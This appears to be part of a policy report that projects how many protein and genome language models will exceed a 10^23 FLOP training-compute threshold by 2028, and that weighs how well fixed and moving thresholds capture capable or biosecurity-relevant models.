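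### Three scenarios to the end of 2028

In December 2026, at least 5 known models are above the line, and the central count is 9. The high count of 11 now looks slightly too high, because it includes the largest Genos model. *Beyond Conditional Computation* reports that Genos-10B trained on 2.2 trillion tokens. A closely related model in the same paper uses 2.87 billion parameters for each token, and if Genos-10B does too, its training took

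6 × 2.87 billion × 2.2 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^22 FLOP

The model would have crossed the line only if it used most of its 10 billion parameters for every token. The scenarios therefore start from 5, 9 and 10 models.

At the end of 2024, three models were above the line, all protein models. The low count has since grown by one model a year, with Evo 2 40B in 2025 and EDEN in 2026. The central count has grown by about three a year.

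| Scenario | Assumption | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | One new model a year | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Central | The total grows by half each year | 9 | 13 or 14 | 20 |
| Fast | The total doubles each year | 10 | 20 | 40 |

In the slow scenario, developers keep announcing models with confirmed figures at the same rate as they have so far. This could happen if the remaining candidates turn out to be below the line and most developers decide larger runs aren't worth the money.

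The central scenario of 20 models in total requires four or five new ones in 2027 and six or seven in 2028. The total would reach 15 if developers kept adding three a year, and 27 if it tripled again in two years, as it did between 2024 and 2026. The figure of 20 is a judgement between those two, because nine models are too few to fit a trend.

The fast scenario has a precedent in AI as a whole. According to Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models*, the number of AI models of all kinds known to exceed 10^23 FLOP was 5 in 2020, 32 in 2022 and 127 in 2024. The count rose fourfold in the last two years, as it does in the fast scenario. Biology's low count now matches the 2020 count for all AI, and would reach 32 by late 2028 if it grew at the same pace. But spending on chatbots grew in those years because they became a huge business, and nothing similar has happened with protein and genome models.

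The scenarios differ partly because they start from different counts of present models. If all three started from nine models, they would end at 11, 20 and 36.

The fast scenario is unlikely for reasons other than cost. It needs 30 new models, and if each were just large enough to cross the line, training them would cost $200,000 to $900,000 each, or $6 million to $27 million in total. Basecamp Research alone has raised several times that. The need for skilled staff may also be less of a constraint. According to the *HyPLM Technical Report*, a research agent (an AI system that carries out research tasks) trained the protein model HyPLM-Flash. If such agents become common, small teams could run training projects that now need specialists.

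The supply of DNA could also grow very quickly. Basecamp Research aims to make its database 100 times larger within two years, in a project with Anthropic, Nvidia and two sequencing companies. If the amount of DNA available for training grew by the same factor, from the 9.7 trillion letters behind EDEN to 970 trillion, one pass over it would take a model of EDEN's size to

6 × 28 billion × 970 trillion ≈ 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP

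That would cost more than $300 million at the November H100 price, over twice what the company has raised, so the company would have to use a smaller model or only some of the data. Even a model with 17 million parameters would reach 10^23 FLOP in a single pass over all the DNA.

### Why the count can rise without a new record

Training Evo 2 40B took 22 times the threshold of 10^23 FLOP, so other developers could exceed the threshold by a wide margin without setting a record. Several have models within a factor of ten of the threshold.

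| Model below the line | Training compute (FLOP) | Increase needed to reach 10^23 |
|---|---|---|
| Genos-10B | 3.8 × 10^22, if 2.87 billion parameters are active | 2.6 times |
| ESM3 7B | 2.5 × 10^22 | 4 times |
| ESMC 600M | 2.2 × 10^22 | 4.6 times |
| E1-600M | 1.5 × 10^22 | 6.7 times |

If each developer doubled its compute every year, a successor to Genos-10B would cross the line during the second year, a successor to ESM3 7B would just about reach it by the end of that year, and successors to the other two models would take about two and a half years. If compute tripled every year, all four successors would cross within two years. The projection matters more for Zhejiang Lab and Profluent, because the developers of the two ESM models have already trained larger models.

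Tencent's HyPLM-Pro, a larger version of HyPLM-Flash now in training, could also exceed 10^23 FLOP. With the same 726 billion training tokens as HyPLM-Flash, it would need about 23 billion parameters to reach that threshold. A 3-billion-parameter version would need 5.6 trillion tokens, fewer than ESMC 6B processed.

Across AI as a whole, many models can exceed a fixed compute threshold even when few are close to the largest training run. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counted at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 FLOP. Historically, only about three notable models a year have come within a tenth of the largest run. In one of the report's scenarios, spending on the largest computing cluster levels off at $30 billion, but the number of notable models above 10^26 FLOP still rises from about 10 in 2027 to 61 in 2030.

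Only 156 of the 324 models met Epoch AI's criteria for being notable, such as many citations or record performance. Epoch AI warns that the full number of published models could easily be four times its projections when a threshold is as far below the frontier as 10^23 FLOP is for general AI. Undercounting should be a smaller problem in biology, where 10^23 FLOP is still close to the largest runs, but it will grow as such runs become routine and attract less notice. Actual totals in 2028, including models that companies never describe, could therefore be higher than any count of known models.

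### The share of biological models

Epoch AI's 2026 database lists 1,196 models released since September 2024. All five models in the low count could belong to that period, because the database generally dates a model by publication and the journal papers on ESM3 and xTrimoPGLM came out in 2025. Those five would make up 0.4% of the 1,196 models, and all ten known candidates would make up only 0.8%.

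That percentage depends heavily on which models are included in the total. About half the database consists of tools for protein engineering and small-molecule design, many of which could never fall under a rule about large sequence models. Five models would be about 7% of the 72 that Epoch AI considers notable.

Only a small share of models exceed the line, even among sequence models. *Viral Proteins Reveal Geometry of Protein Language Models* (2026) lists 13 models from the ESM2, ESM3 and ESMC families, and only ESM3 98B and ESMC 6B are clearly above the line. *GENEB* compares 40 genome models, and probably none of them exceeds the line. Only two have as many as 7 billion parameters, and one of them, Evo 1, is below it. The next largest models have 4 billion parameters and would have to process 4.2 trillion tokens in training to cross it.

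The share of models above the line is unlikely to grow much. Developers released about 70 of the database's models a month, a rate that would produce roughly 1,700 more in two years. The central scenario adds 11 models above the line in that time, or 0.6% of the new releases, and the fast scenario adds 30, or 1.8%. Unless most of the field starts doing large training runs, a threshold of 10^23 FLOP will continue to exclude nearly all biological models.

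In the European Commission's January 2026 data, the four sequence models known to be above the line made up less than 3% of the models with a compute estimate but accounted for nearly half of all the training compute. Text models adapted for biology probably account for much of the rest. A regulator concerned with very large investments would therefore get fairly good coverage from four reports.

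Some of those reports would contain little new information. Epoch AI found documented risk assessments for only 2.5% of the models in its database, mostly chatbots. Evo 2 is one of the few biological models with an assessment, and Biohub says it also assessed ESMC before releasing the weights. A rule that covered smaller models would reach more developers who have not looked at the risks.

### Whether the most capable models are above the line

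The argument for using compute as a first filter is that models trained with more compute usually predict sequences better than similar models trained with less. Tests in the *HyPLM Technical Report* support this. On proteins that HyPLM-Flash had not seen in training, the perplexity of Meta's ESM2 models, where lower is better, fell from 6.17 with 650 million parameters to 5.30 with 3 billion and 4.76 for the largest version. ESMC's fell from 5.59 with 600 million parameters to 4.11 with 6 billion, the best score of any model in the comparison. A regulator who knew only the training compute would have ranked the models correctly within each family.

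The ranking is much less reliable for particular tasks and for comparisons between model families. HyPLM-Flash took 2.8 × 10^21 FLOP to train, about 1/85 as much as ESMC 6B, but the two are statistically tied at predicting the effects of mutations across 217 sets of laboratory measurements. On that test's public leaderboard, the top two models that take a single sequence as input are predictors that researchers built on the output of protein language models and trained with labelled examples.

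Genome models show a similar pattern. Gengram-10B, the model with a DNA lookup table in *Beyond Conditional Computation*, has 2.87 billion active parameters and was trained on 200 billion tokens. That comes to about 3.4 × 10^21 FLOP, less than 1/600 of the compute for Evo 2 40B, but Gengram-10B did better than Evo 2 at telling primate DNA from that of other mammals.

The table shows the best model on four tests from the two papers and whether the line would catch it.

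| Test | Best model | Training compute (FLOP) | Above the line? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing hidden amino acids | ESMC 6B | 2.4 × 10^23 | Yes |
| Finding distant amino acids that touch in the folded protein | HyPLM-Flash | 2.8 × 10^21 | No |
| Predicting the local shape of the protein chain | ESM3, open version | 2.5 to 2.7 × 10^21 | No |
| Recognising exons, the parts of genes that a cell keeps when it processes RNA | Gengram-10B | 3.4 × 10^21 | No |

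Four tests are a small sample, and the developers of HyPLM-Flash and Gengram-10B chose and ran the ones that their models won. HyPLM-Flash and ESM3 also trained on protein structures, which gives them an advantage on the two structural tests, but this supports the view that the type of data matters. Basecamp Research, which has an interest in promoting the value of its data, likewise concluded from its scaling experiments that the quality and diversity of training data matter as much as model size.

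Training data matters even more for biological weapons, the risk that the executive order put first. The line covers Evo 2 40B and EDEN, whose developers left viruses that infect humans out of the training data. It misses the ESM2 models, which were trained on viral proteins as well as others. A compute threshold can therefore cover models with a safeguard and miss models without it, though training on viral proteins doesn't make ESM2 dangerous. The line does cover ESMC 6B, which was also trained on viral proteins and is free to download.

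General-purpose AI is another gap in the line's coverage. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that GPT-6 models can design proteins by reasoning and writing code, and that laboratory tests found evidence of binding to five targets. Like Galactica, these models were presumably trained mostly on text, so only a general rule such as the order's 10^26 threshold could cover them, however good they became at biology.

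A threshold at 10^23 FLOP therefore works reasonably well for finding the largest general sequence models, which can serve as a base for many other tools, but poorly for finding the best model for a given task. A regulator worried about a particular ability, such as predicting how mutations change a virus, would do better to look at a model's training data and test results.

### A line that moves with the largest run

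A regulator could set the threshold at a fraction of the largest known run instead of keeping it at 10^23 FLOP. Epoch AI's forecast treats a model as near the frontier if its training took more than a tenth of the compute used for the largest model. The same rule would put the line for biology models at 2.25 × 10^23 FLOP today. The table shows which current models each rule would catch, among those with a compute estimate.

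| Rule | Line in December 2026 (FLOP) | Models above it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed line | 10^23 | Evo 2 40B, EDEN 28B, ESM3 98B, xTrimoPGLM-100B, ESMC 6B |
| Half of the largest biological run | 1.1 × 10^24 | Evo 2 40B, EDEN 28B |
| A tenth of the largest biological run | 2.25 × 10^23 | The same five as the fixed line |
| A hundredth of the largest biological run | 2.25 × 10^22 | Those five, Evo 2 7B, ESM2-15B, Evo 1, ESM3 7B and probably Genos-10B |
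| A tenth of the largest general AI run | About 2 × 10^25 | None |

The fixed line and the one-tenth rule now happen to give the same result for all five models. The one-tenth rule sets a lower threshold than the fixed line whenever the record is below 10^24 FLOP, as it was until EvolutionaryScale announced ESM3 in June 2024. In 2022, when ESM2-15B held the record, a tenth of its compute was about 8 × 10^21 FLOP. The rule would have caught both ESM2-15B and ESM2-3B, which were both below the fixed line.

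From now on, the moving line would be more lenient than the fixed one. If the largest run grows 2.3-fold a year, as it did from xTrimoPGLM-100B to Evo 2, a tenth of it will be about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP by the end of 2028. Of today's five models, only Evo 2 40B and EDEN would be above that. At 3.7-fold a year, the line would reach 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP, above all five models. In either case, a new model as capable as ESM3 98B could go unreported, even though its potential for misuse would be the same as before.

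A moving line is also harder for developers to follow. ESMC 6B is only 5% above the one-tenth line, so a small upward correction to Evo 2's compute figure could put ESMC 6B below it. A developer planning a similar model couldn't be sure of its duties, because a rival might announce a larger run before training finished. One unusually large run would raise the line for all other developers, but only if the run were made public.

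The main advantage of a moving line is that it keeps the number of reports manageable when a field grows as fast as general AI has. Biology is far from needing one. In the central scenario, six or seven new models cross the fixed line in 2028, and in the fast one 20 do, which is fewer than two a month. If the number became a problem, a regulator could raise the fixed line at announced intervals, so developers would know the rule before they started training. The 2023 order already required the Secretary of Commerce to keep its technical conditions up to date.
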